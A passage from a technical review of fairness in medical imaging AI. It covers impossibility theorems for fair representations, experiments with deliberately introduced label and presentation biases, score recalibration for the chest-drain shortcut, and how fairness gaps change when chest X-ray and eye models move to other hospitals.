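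Another theorem applies even when the patient population does not change. Lechner and colleagues prove that one set of features cannot both allow perfect prediction of two different diseases and ensure that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both, unless each disease is equally common in the two groups. The perfect classifier for the first disease is itself built on the features, so it must satisfy equalized odds for the second disease, and vice versa. The frequency of each disease given the other must then be the same in both groups, and those frequencies determine the joint distribution of the two diseases, including their prevalences. The result is relevant to chest X-ray models, which often use one set of features for a dozen or more findings, because matching the groups' features among patients with and without effusion does not match them for heart failure.

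The theorem covers only perfect accuracy with exact fairness, so it does not rule out a compromise. *Fair Representation* (2021) proves that a representation can approximately satisfy several group fairness criteria for tasks not known in advance, but can satisfy them exactly only where the criteria are compatible.

Many papers nevertheless report that their representations are fair. Lechner and colleagues explain that in most of them the designer had access to the distribution on which fairness was later measured. The impossibility proofs also use a worst-case population that no real hospital resembles. They show that no fairness guarantee can hold for every population, but they don't provide an estimate of how badly a model will do at a nearby hospital.

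### Features that are only approximately invariant

All the guarantees for fair representations assume exact invariance, and no training method achieves it. In the chest X-ray experiments of Parikh and colleagues, probes could still predict sex from the fair features with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.64.

At the source, the parity gap still has an upper limit for such features. Any classifier built on R can also be used as a crude detector of the group, and its parity gap measures how well it detects the group. It cannot do this better than the best possible probe, so if that probe has an AUROC of a, the classifier's parity gap is at most 2a − 1. For an AUROC of 0.62, the limit is 0.24. Parikh and colleagues measured a gap of 0.01 in that case, so the limit is very loose. It is also uncertain, because 0.62 comes from the best of their five probes and a better probe may exist.

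A pure prevalence shift preserves approximate class-conditional invariance as well as it preserves exact invariance. It doesn't change the features of sick and healthy patients in each group, so any mismatch between groups stays the same size. Other shifts can magnify the mismatch. Suppose the features of sick men and sick women match except on images from portable machines, which make up 2% of the source images of sick patients. Suppose also that on those images the model detects the disease in every man and misses it in every woman. The gap in true-positive rate at the source is then 2 percentage points, and a probe would barely detect the mismatch. At a hospital where portable machines produce 60% of the images of sick patients, the gap is 60 points. None of the theorems above lets a developer bound this growth from source data alone.

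The futility result also does not cover partial removal, because it defines a fair representation as one with no group information left. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the benefits reported in earlier studies came from methods that removed the information only partly and discouraged the network from relying on it. If they are right, the gains came from training on limited data, a case the proofs exclude by assuming unlimited data.

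## Experiments with biases introduced on purpose

The proofs assume unlimited patients and complete removal of group information. Real training has neither, so only experiments can show whether removing this information helps in practice. A good experiment needs a dataset whose bias researchers know exactly. No archive provides this, so they introduce the bias themselves. They take real medical images, treat the recorded labels as correct, and alter the training images or labels of one group in a chosen way. They then train a model and test it on unaltered images. The altered training set stands in for a biased archive, and the unaltered test set for a hospital without that bias.

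### What a known bias does to an ordinary model

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, studied under-diagnosis in ordinary models, with no fairness method involved. Some sick patients in one group carry the label "healthy", and the network learns from those labels. What it learns for an image x is a weighted average over the groups:

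$$P_{\text{train}}(Y=1 \mid x) = \sum_g P_{\text{train}}(Y=1 \mid x, g)\, P_{\text{train}}(g \mid x)$$

The last factor is the chance that a patient with this image belongs to group g. When separability is high, this chance is close to 0 or 1, and the network can learn a different rule for each group.

Suppose 60% of both men and women with a certain kind of image have the disease, but doctors failed to record it in a quarter of the sick women. In the training labels, 60% of the men with such an image are positive, but only 45% of the women. A network that can distinguish the sexes learns both rates, so at a threshold of 50% it flags the men but not the women. A network that cannot distinguish them learns the average, which is 52.5% if men and women are equally common, and flags everyone with such an image. If doctors had missed half of the sick women, the women's rate would be 30% and the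 average 45%, so the second network would flag no one. Low separability therefore protects the affected group from a mild labelling bias but spreads the harm of a severe one to all patients, which a fairness gap cannot reveal.

To test this, the researchers used five public datasets: the chest X-rays of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the skin images of HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, and the retinal photographs of PAPILA. They paired each dataset with the protected attributes it records, which gave eleven dataset-attribute pairs. Separability was above 0.9 for all six chest X-ray pairs, 0.89 for skin type in Fitzpatrick17k, 0.81 for age in PAPILA, 0.80 for age in HAM10000 and 0.72 for sex in HAM10000. It was lowest for sex in PAPILA.

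Jones and colleagues relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and compared the two sets on unaltered test labels. In the five dataset-attribute pairs with separability below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above that level, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group mostly kept its accuracy, except for sex in MIMIC-CXR, where men also did significantly worse. They believe the network had learned separate rules for men and women, so fewer images contributed to the men's rule.

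They also froze each network and retrained its last layer to predict the group. Among models trained on the biased labels, the more separable the groups were, the more group information the features encoded. They found no significant association among models trained on the original labels. A labelling bias that affects one group makes group information useful for predicting the labels.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) showed with mammograms, in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, that the size of the affected group matters too. They trained ordinary models to sort about 192,000 images into dense and non-dense breast tissue. In one set of experiments, they grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00). In another, they assigned the images at random to three equal groups, which no network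 could tell apart (0.50). In one group at a time, they took 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories and relabelled their images as non-dense.

Developers usually choose a model's threshold on validation data that share the faults of the training data. The researchers therefore set the threshold twice, once with clean validation labels and once with biased ones, each time for an overall false-positive rate of 10%. The table gives the true-positive rate for the group with the mislabelled images.

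| Group with mislabelled images | Share of all images | No mislabelling | Threshold from clean labels | Threshold from biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic scanners | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| A random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

For the two small groups, most of the damage comes from the model, which learned a faulty rule for their images and a sound rule for the rest. For Hologic, almost all the damage comes from the threshold. Mislabelled dense breasts get fairly high scores, and in the biased validation set they count as false positives. To keep the false-positive rate at 10%, the developer has to raise the threshold, and the model then misses many truly dense breasts. When only one of the three random groups had bad labels, the true-positive rate fell to about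 0.83 in all three, so the gap between them stayed near zero and did not reveal the harm.

### Fair representations on eleven tasks

The study in which Jones and colleagues proved the futility result also contains the largest controlled test of fair representations on medical images. It reuses the five datasets and eleven pairs, with every disease in a dataset counted as "positive" and the rest as "negative". The researchers altered the training data of one group: women, non-White patients, patients aged 60 or over, or patients with darker skin. They made three biased versions of each training set:

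- For *presentation bias*, they blurred the images of half of the group's sick patients. This imitates a disease that looks different in one group.
- For *prevalence bias*, they deleted half of the group's sick patients, which makes the disease look rarer in that group.
- For *annotation bias*, they relabelled half of the group's sick patients as healthy, which imitates under-diagnosis.

Including the unaltered version, there were four training sets per pair. They trained an ordinary model, a model with marginal adversarial removal and a model with class-conditional removal five times each on every set, for a total of 660 runs. They then measured the difference in accuracy between each fair model and the ordinary one, separately for each group.

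When neither the training nor the test images were altered, the fair models did worse than the ordinary ones or about the same for both groups in all eleven pairs, as expected from the proof. The proof does not determine the size of the loss, which was greatest where separability was lowest. Jones and colleagues suggest that when the group is hard to read from an image, the few features that reveal it are entangled with those that reveal the disease, so removing them also damages the information about the disease.

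With a shift, fair representations helped most under presentation bias, where they raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group in the highly separable pairs and barely changed it for the other group. They gave little benefit under prevalence bias and annotation bias. At low separability, they substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. When the three biases were pooled, the association between separability and the benefit of removal was statistically significant. Class-conditional removal followed the same pattern as marginal removal.

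The way each bias was introduced partly explains these results. In the presentation experiment, every blurred training image came from a sick patient in one group, so blur indicated both the disease and the group. An adversary trained to detect the group will push the extractor to ignore blur, which is useless on the sharp test images. Removing group information does not correct wrong labels, however. A model without access to the patient's sex has to average the men's correct labels with the women's wrong ones. In the example above, where half of the sick women are mislabelled, this makes the model miss sick men as well.

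Separability looks like a useful predictor of success because a developer can measure it before training a fair model, but the evidence comes from eleven pairs that are far from independent. All six pairs with separability above 0.9 are chest X-rays from two archives, and all five below it are eye or skin images, including PAPILA, the smallest dataset. The pattern could therefore be due to image type or number of patients as much as separability. The researchers also used the same training settings for all datasets, apart from a smaller batch size for PAPILA, and a strength of removal that suits chest X-rays may be too strong for a small set of retinal photographs.

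A second doubt is how much information about group membership the fair models had lost. Jones and colleagues picked settings at which their own adversary could do no better than always guessing the larger group, but the probing studies show that this is weak evidence that the information was removed.

### Chest X-rays and census records with unequal prevalence

Parikh and colleagues did check removal with independent probes. They used two CheXpert tasks, edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and five tabular datasets on topics such as income, credit and reoffending. They deleted half of the CheXpert images of sick women to create a strong difference in prevalence. Edema then appeared in about 20% of the women's test images and 31% of the men's. In the tabular data, they deleted half of the positive cases in the group that already had fewer of them.

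The main removal method was the fair normalizing flow, a network of reversible steps that reshapes the features until the groups' distributions match. The table compares results for edema with results on the Dutch census, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation. The calibration gap is the difference between men and women in how far the average predicted risk lies from the true rate.

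| Task | Model | AUROC for the task | AUROC of the sex probe | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in predictive value | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Edema | Marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Edema | Class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
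| Dutch census | Marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Dutch census | Class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

On edema, removal barely changed the AUROC for the disease, the usual measure of lost performance, but the last two columns show other harms. Predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are really sick, differed twice as much between the sexes after marginal removal as before. The model also overestimated women's risk by about 7 percentage points on average after marginal removal and underestimated men's by about 3, whereas the ordinary model was almost exactly right for women and about 1 point too low for men. The fair model's error rates are more equal, but a doctor who reads the score as a probability would be better served by the ordinary model.

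Marginal removal halved the equalized odds gap on edema, from 0.10 to 0.05, and did nearly the same on cardiomegaly, but it raised the gap on the Dutch census from 0.05 to 0.31. It also raised the gap on three of the other four tabular datasets, the exception being the reoffending data. The size of the difference in prevalence probably accounts for much of this. In the census data, 20% of women and 62% of men had high-level occupations after the deletions, a difference four times as large as in edema. A model has to make many more mistakes on the census data to flag both groups at the same rate, and AUROC fell by 0.19.

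The results also depended on how strongly the researchers enforced invariance. On edema, the equalized-odds gap under marginal removal was 0.09 at the weakest setting, 0.02 at the middle one and 0.05 at the strongest. The gap for cardiomegaly also narrowed and then widened, while the parity gap shrank with each increase in strength. An ordinary model that has learned the higher prevalence in men tends to flag both sick and healthy men more readily. Weakening that tendency at first brings the error rates of men and women together. But because men are sick more often, the error rates separate again in the other direction if invariance is enforced until the model flags both groups equally often.

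This fits the suspicion of Parikh and colleagues that incomplete removal explains the successes in earlier papers. They did not rerun the earlier studies, but they tried standard adversarial training on the same CheXpert tasks, at eight strengths with five training runs each. On edema, it left an equalized-odds gap of only 0.03, yet a probe could still predict sex from the features with an AUROC of 0.95. Someone who looked only at the gap would have wrongly attributed the fairness to sex-invariant features.

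Sex information can be removed more fully, but disease prediction then suffers more. A side study tested 51 configurations of various methods on edema, where an ordinary model had a disease AUROC of 0.84. Obliviator, an erasure method, reduced the probe to chance but lowered the disease AUROC to about 0.75. An MMD penalty came close to chance only when the features were reduced to two numbers, and its disease AUROC was 0.82 or lower. After LEACE, which removes what a linear formula can find, the probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.96. Each configuration was trained only once, so small differences between them mean little.

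The CheXpert experiments do not test fairness under shift, because the researchers deleted the same share of sick women's images from the training, validation and test sets. Only the tabular experiments changed the prevalence between training and use, so the study has no result for medical images under changing prevalence. In the tabular experiments, the models trained on groups with equal prevalence and were tested on groups whose prevalence differed by increasing amounts. With marginal removal, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional removal, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32. These results match the theorem on prevalence shifts, but the test was an easy one, because deleting cases at random does not change the distribution of features among the sick or among the healthy.

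### Correcting the scores and leaving the features alone

If the trouble lies in how a model uses group information, it may be easier to fix the model's last step than to remove that information from the representation. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested such a fix on a well-known shortcut. Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain. Drains are visible on X-rays, so a network trained to find pneumothorax can learn to find drains instead. It then misses patients without a drain, who are still waiting for treatment. The groups here are images with and without a drain, so the study concerns shortcuts in general rather than a protected attribute.

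One experiment used a training set built from CheXpert in which 75% of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases had a drain and 75% of the other images had none. The test images were balanced over the four combinations of disease and drain. The model was scored separately on cases that fit the shortcut of treating a drain as a sign of pneumothorax (pneumothorax with a drain, no pneumothorax without one) and on cases that contradict it (pneumothorax without a drain, no pneumothorax with one). The ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.995 on the first group and 0.23 on the second. Given a patient with pneumothorax but no drain and a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax, it ranked the patient without pneumothorax higher 77% of the time.

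Kina and Petersen see this as a fault of calibration. Ordinary training fits each group's scores to that group's prevalence in the training data, which is high for images with a drain and low for images without. The remedy is to convert both groups' scores to one common prevalence π\*. The odds of the corrected score r\* are the odds of the original score r, multiplied by a factor that depends on π\* and on the group's own prevalence, π_g:

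$$\frac{r^*}{1-r^*} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{\pi^*\,(1-\pi_g)}{\pi_g\,(1-\pi^*)}$$

Suppose the prevalence is 75% among images with a drain and 25% among images without, and π\* is 50%. A patient with a drain and a score of 60% drops to 33%, because 60% is below the group's prevalence of 75%. A patient without a drain and a score of 40% rises to 67%, because 40% is above the group's prevalence of 25%, so the second patient now ranks above the first. In practice, the researchers fitted a separate correction curve to each group on validation images, weighted so that sick and healthy patients counted equally.

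This correction left the network unchanged and raised the AUROC on the contradicting cases from 0.23 to 0.73. It lowered the AUROC on the fitting cases from 0.995 to 0.73, because the near-perfect score there had depended on the drain. A rising correction curve keeps the order of patients within a group, so the gain came from shifting the two groups' scores relative to each other. The ordinary model had learned signs of the disease as well as of the drain, and the disease signs were useful even though information about the drain had not been removed from its features.

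On SIIM-ACR, a second public set of chest X-rays, recalibration raised the AUROC on contradicting cases from 0.50 to 0.73 and lowered it on fitting cases from 0.99 to 0.89. Recalibration also worked with two general-purpose medical image models whose features the researchers kept frozen, which rules out removing information during training. With one of them, MedSigLIP, it overcorrected, raising the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.87 on contradicting cases and lowering it from 0.89 to 0.76 on fitting ones.

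Recalibration did slightly better than one method that cleans the representation, class-conditional adversarial training with the drain in place of a protected attribute. Recalibration reached an AUROC of 0.73 on both the fitting and the contradicting cases, while adversarial training reached 0.69 and 0.68. There were only 100 test images, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. With 25 sick and 25 healthy patients, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07. The researchers trained each model ten times, but that measures the variation between training runs, not the variation from which images were in the test set. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is far beyond chance, but the lead over adversarial training could be due to chance.

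Recalibration also requires knowing at prediction time whether the image shows a drain, which adversarial training does not. The researchers' own drain detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on a small test, and for CheXpert they kept only the images on which it was most confident. If recalibration were applied to a protected attribute, the hospital would have to supply each patient's sex or race and apply a different correction to each group, which fair representation learning is largely meant to avoid.

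Parikh and colleagues' results on census data support the same conclusion about where to intervene. Forcing the final score, rather than the features, to have the same distribution in both groups gave nearly the same fairness results as marginal removal from the features, but with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71. A lighter penalty, which matched only the average scores of men and women within each outcome, did not reduce the equalized-odds gap. A similar penalty that Kina and Petersen tried on SIIM-ACR raised the AUROC on contradicting cases only from 0.50 to 0.58.

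Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, went further and used the group information in training. Segmentation means outlining a structure in an image, and their biased labels were outlines drawn too tightly or too loosely for one group. During training, their network kept separate settings for how each group's outlines were drawn. At prediction time it applied the settings of the group with the cleaner outlines to everyone, so it did not need to know the patient's group. In one experiment, they shrank the outlines of all the women in a set of face photographs. The gap between women and men in overlap with the true outlines was 21 percentage points for an ordinary model and 9 for theirs. However, the method requires someone to decide which group has the cleaner labels.

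The same study compared an ordinary model with two standard ways of hiding the group, adversarial training and an MMD penalty. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the two methods widened the gap from 5.5 points to 6.7 and 6.3, respectively. On images of skin lesions, they narrowed the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 points to 13.9 and 13.0, but average overlap fell by more than a point.

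### What an invented bias leaves out

These experiments favour fair representation learning because the researchers introduced the bias in a group they had chosen, then removed information about that same group. A developer with a real archive does not know which group the bias affects, or whether any group is affected. Failures in these experiments are therefore more informative than successes. The losses at low separability are a reason for caution elsewhere. The gains under blur show only that removal can work when the clue is easy to separate from the disease.

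Real differences in presentation are rarely like blur. Many are differences in the signs of the disease itself, such as its severity, so removing information about the group would hide those signs too. The label errors in the experiments are also simpler than real ones. Jones and colleagues relabelled sick patients at random, so the mislabelled and correctly labelled patients looked alike. Doctors tend to miss particular patients, such as those with early or mild disease, and a network can learn that pattern as if it were medical knowledge. Stanley and colleagues came a little closer to real errors by mislabelling only the less extreme of the dense categories, where a reader might be unsure.

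Researchers also choose how much bias to introduce. A bias affecting a quarter or half of the sick patients in one group is enough for an effect to show in a few training runs, but nobody knows what share is affected in a real archive. Each experiment changed only one thing at a time, whereas most real shifts combine several changes.

Jones and colleagues assumed that every difference between groups that they introduced was spurious and would vanish at the next hospital. They note that a disease can really be more common in one group, in which case a model should use that information, and that someone who knows the disease has to decide whether a difference is a bias. This was easy to decide in their experiments because they had created the differences themselves by deleting patients.

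Some of these archives probably contained under-diagnosis before any was added, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 study. They expect it to be weaker than what they added, though it might explain part of the variation between datasets. According to the later study, a proper test needs biased data for training and unbiased data for testing, but anyone who had the unbiased data could simply train on them.

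A hospital has only its recorded labels, and errors in them can distort the measured fairness gap. In the face experiment, Parikh and colleagues measured the gap against both the faulty outlines and the true ones. When they raised the share of shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the faulty outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, which made the model look fairer, but the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

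## Imaging models tested at hospitals they were not trained on

Researchers can learn little from the experiments with introduced biases about how fair an imaging model will be at another hospital, where patients, machines and labelling habits all differ at once. They can test this by running the model on an archive from that hospital, but then they no longer know which biases the data contain.

### One archive for training and five for testing

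The largest test of this kind is in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, one for each combination of four tasks, four protected attributes, six training algorithms, 12 settings of the training parameters and three random starting points. Three of the tasks were to detect effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly. The fourth was to recognise scans labelled "No Finding", on which the radiologist reported nothing wrong. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined.

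The algorithms were:

- ordinary training
- ReSample, which changes how often the network sees images from each group, and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups on which the network does worst
- DANN and CDANN, which remove group information from the features with an adversary (DANN aims for marginal invariance and CDANN for class-conditional invariance)
- a running average of the network's weights during training, a general technique for making networks work better on new data, which ignores groups

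They then tested the networks on five other chest X-ray archives without any further training. The archives differ greatly, as the table shows.

| Archive | Place | Images | Patients aged 80 or over | No Finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Records race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | Yes |
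| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 0.9% | no label | no label | 28.4% | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 22.6% | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 5.1% | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | No |

Effusion is less common here in the first two archives than in the figures of Glocker and colleagues, who selected different images. Yang and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between sites in both the frequency of the conditions and the images themselves, so these are compound shifts.

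Their fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model misses illness. For a disease, it uses the false-negative rate, the share of patients with the disease whom the model misses. For "No Finding" it uses the false-positive rate, because a false positive there means that the model calls a sick patient healthy. They compared patients aged 80 or over with those aged 18 to 40, Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men.

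Ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups on the Boston test images. For cardiomegaly, the gap between the oldest and youngest adults was 20 points. Some models trained with GroupDRO or DANN closed that gap while keeping a similar AUROC, so a developer who tested only on Boston patients would have concluded that the problem was solved.

### Accuracy carried over, but fairness often did not

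The researchers tested whether models' home results in Boston predict their results elsewhere by comparing many models within each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute. In all 16 pairs, AUROC in Boston had a strong positive correlation with AUROC on the outside archives.

By contrast, the correlation between a model's fairness gap at the training hospital and its gap at outside hospitals was negative in five pairs and positive but below 0.5 in three more. The highest correlation was 0.98, for effusion by age. For pneumothorax by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so a developer who picked the fairer of two models in Boston would usually have picked the one that was less fair elsewhere.

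Some of this may be noise. The Boston test set had 5,027 images of Black women. If pneumothorax is as common among them as in the whole archive, about 170 of those images show it, which gives the false-negative rate a standard error of about four percentage points. Noise of that size weakens a real correlation but does not normally make it negative.

Fairness carried over at least moderately in half of the pairs. An ordinary network in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also had the same weaker groups across archives. It did worse for women than for men, and worst for patients under 40, on CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. The evidence for the younger patients is an F1 score, which combines the share of sick patients found with the share of flagged patients who are sick. F1 falls when a disease is rarer, even if the error rates stay the same, so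 young patients may score low partly because they are healthier.

*An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* describes an ordinary model that detects weak heart pumping on chest CT scans. It worked best for men and for patients aged 65 or over at both the first hospital and a second one. That comparison used AUROC, which can stay stable across sites even when error rates at a fixed threshold diverge.

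### Where a new gap comes from

Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into parts. Take any error rate, and write Δ for the change in a group's rate between the source hospital and the target hospital. For women and men,

$$\text{gap}_{\text{target}} = \text{gap}_{\text{source}} + \Delta_{\text{women}} - \Delta_{\text{men}}$$

where each gap is the women's rate minus the men's.

Their worked example is an ordinary "No Finding" model that they trained on CheXpert, from Stanford, and tested on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. A false positive is a sick patient whom the model wrongly clears. At Stanford, the false-positive rate was 0.1 percentage points lower for women than for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Boston, it was 3.2 points higher for women. The model wrongly cleared 39 more of every 1,000 sick women in Boston than at Stanford, and 8 more of every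 1,000 sick men. These increases imply a gap of 3.0 points rather than 3.2 because the published figures are rounded.

Almost all of the gap between the sexes in Boston came from moving the model there from Stanford, and no audit of Stanford patients could have found it. The model got worse for both sexes, which cannot be seen from the gap alone. In the other tasks and attributes the researchers examined, the shift also harmed groups unequally, and this made up a significant part of the gap at outside hospitals.

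The formula is an arithmetic identity that holds for any model, so it doesn't explain why the women's rate rose more. A hospital also needs its own confirmed diagnoses to use it. If the decision threshold stays fixed, a change in prevalence alone leaves each group's false-positive rate unchanged, so the rise can't be explained just by "No Finding" being four times as common in Boston. Either the sick patients' images or the labels differed between hospitals, or the threshold moved.

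The decision threshold may well have differed between hospitals, because Yang and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset to maximise the F1 score, and the threshold that does this depends on prevalence. A new threshold can raise the false-positive rate by different amounts in two groups. A hospital without labels would have to keep the developer's threshold, and might see a larger or smaller gap between groups than the published one.

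The formula also shows how a gap measured at home can mislead. Suppose that moving to a certain hospital raises the error rate for women by three points more than for men, whichever model the hospital uses. A model with no gap at home then has a three-point gap at the new hospital. A second model, whose error rate at home is three points lower for women than for men, has no gap there. The model that was fairer at home is less fair at the new hospital, as in the pairs with a negative correlation.

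Yang and colleagues also tested how much of the gaps in Boston came from the patient mix by rebalancing the test images so that age, race and disease prevalence were uniform. Some gaps shrank, but large ones remained, so differences in prevalence were not the only cause, even at the hospital where the model was built.

### Choosing a model without seeing the new hospital

If the fairness gap at the training hospital is an unreliable guide, a developer needs another way to choose among candidate models. Yang and colleagues tested eight rules, each of which picks the model with the highest or lowest value of a metric measured in Boston. One rule picks the model with the smallest fairness gap. Two others pick the model from whose features a probe predicts the patient's group least well, as measured by the probe's accuracy or AUROC. The rules chose only among models whose overall AUROC was within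 5% of the best ordinary model's.

They compared each rule's choice with that of an "oracle", which uses the target data to pick the model with the smallest gap there. No developer could do this, but it shows the smallest gap available from the same set of models. If the oracle's model has a gap of 4 points at some hospital and the rule's model has a gap of 9, the rule's loss is 5 points in that setting. The researchers averaged this loss over 42 settings, each a combination of outside archive, task and attribute.

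Both rules that minimised group information had a lower average loss than the rule that minimised the home gap. When the researchers took the model with the smallest home gap from each algorithm, DANN, the marginal adversarial method, had the lowest average loss. This is the best evidence from real hospitals for fair representation learning.

One possible reason is that two biases can happen to cancel among Boston patients, making the gap between groups small at the training hospital, but may not cancel in Hanoi. A model with little information about a patient's group has fewer ways to treat groups differently.

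The published P values make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Yang and colleagues report about 10⁻⁹³ for the advantage of the accuracy-based probe rule over the smallest-gap rule, and about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for that of DANN over ordinary training. These values are too small to come from 42 settings. The test ranks two sets of values together and checks whether one set tends to rank lower. With 42 values in each set, the P value would be about 10⁻²⁴ even if every value in one set ranked below every value in the other.

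The tiny P values come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples of each average. Each resample averages 42 settings drawn at random from the original 42, with repeats allowed. The spread of these averages is a fair measure of uncertainty, but the P values also depend on how many resamples the researchers choose to draw. Drawing 10,000 would have made them even smaller without adding data from any new hospital.

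If the test compared 1,000 resampled averages with another 1,000, the P values imply that the accuracy-based probe rule had the lower loss in about 76% of random pairs of resamples. The figure is about 59% for the AUROC-based rule and about 80% for DANN against ordinary training. Chance would give 50%. If the averages are independent, these leads are all smaller than one standard error. A setting-by-setting comparison might give a clearer answer, because every rule faced the same 42 settings.

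The 42 settings are also not independent pieces of evidence, because all the models learned from one archive and the same outside images appear in many settings. CheXpert supplies 16 settings (four tasks and four attributes). NIH, PadChest and VinDr supply eight each, because they record age and sex but not race. SIIM supplies two, because it has labels for pneumothorax only. Only eight settings involve race, all of them at Stanford.

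At the hospitals they were trained on, "No Finding" models with smaller gaps in the false-positive rate tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. The theory predicts this trade-off when prevalence differs between groups. The models with smaller false-positive gaps also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, a summary of accuracy that suits uncommon conditions. The comparison of selection rules covered only the gap in missed illness, so a model that does well on that measure may still give one group misleading risk estimates at the new hospital.

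In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, advised hospitals to evaluate any outside model thoroughly on their own data, and to train their own models if they have enough data. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require clinical AI models to be tested at outside sites.

### Why adversarial removal looked better here than in the controlled experiments

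Jones and colleagues deliberately introduced biases and found that removing group information seldom helped except when the bias was blur. DANN nevertheless gave the smallest gaps at outside hospitals, which contradicts that finding less than it appears to.

Jones and colleagues measured accuracy in each group, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the gap between groups, which can also shrink through levelling down. The AUROC requirement limits levelling down but does not prevent it. If the best ordinary model has an AUROC of 0.85, a model with 0.81 can still qualify.

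The studies also differed in the strength of removal. Jones and colleagues chose settings at which their adversary failed. Yang and colleagues tried 12 random settings for each combination of task, algorithm and attribute, then kept only models whose AUROC had barely fallen, which favours mild removal. Their study may therefore be an example of the incomplete removal that Parikh and colleagues suspect explains earlier successes.

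Yang and colleagues measured the information left in the favoured models with logistic regression, a linear probe, so "encodes least" refers only to information in linear form. The total amount left in these models is unknown.

More recent work also finds smaller gaps between groups after adversarial training when models are tested on data from the training hospital. In *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect three conditions on MIMIC-CXR. They divided the lowest group's true-positive rate by the highest group's, did the same for the false-positive rate, and subtracted the average of the two ratios from one, so zero means equal rates. Adversarial training lowered this measure from 0.316 to 0.203 for race and from 0.112 to 0.044 for sex, but also reduced AUROC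 by 0.010.

They proposed a different method, which leaves the group information in the features and penalises errors in the group where they are currently worst. Averaged over age, race and sex, it reached 0.127, against 0.154 for adversarial training. The standard error on the adversarial figure was 0.055, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither method was tested on patients from another hospital.

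The kind of shift also matters. Each bias that Jones and colleagues introduced affected one group in one known way, whereas moving a model to another hospital changes many cues at once. Some of the links between group and disease in Boston will be absent in Alicante, and a model that relies less on them should do better there. Other changes, such as a different labelling policy, are unrelated to the group information in the features.

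Every outside test by Yang and colleagues used chest X-rays, the type of image on which Jones and colleagues found removal least harmful. Their skin and eye experiments each used a single dataset. On 32,259 skin images, the gaps were already below 2 points. On 6,800 eye images, the gap in missed retinopathy between patients aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was 43 points. Yang and colleagues did not test whether adversarial removal would still help with such images at a new clinic.

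### Changing the images and keeping the patients

Testing a model at a different hospital changes both the patients and the equipment. In *FairDomain*, Tian, Wen and colleagues (2024) separated the two by collecting two kinds of image of the back of the eye, en face and scanning laser ophthalmoscopy (SLO), from the same patients, all seen at a large Harvard eye hospital between 2010 and 2021. They used images from 10,000 patients to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, and images from another 10,000 to outline the optic disc and the cup, the hollow at the disc's centre.

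Models were trained on one type of image and tested on the other. Because the patients were the same, any change in the fairness gaps between groups had to come from the images and their annotations, not from age, race or prevalence. The gaps grew significantly on the new image type. This matches the theory, in which no fairness criterion is guaranteed to still hold when the appearance of the disease changes.

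Tian and colleagues tried existing methods for two situations: domain adaptation, and domain generalisation, in which the developer does not have even unlabelled images of the new type during training. To both they added a component that they call fair identity attention, which works as follows:

1. The network turns the image into a set of features, one for each part of the picture.
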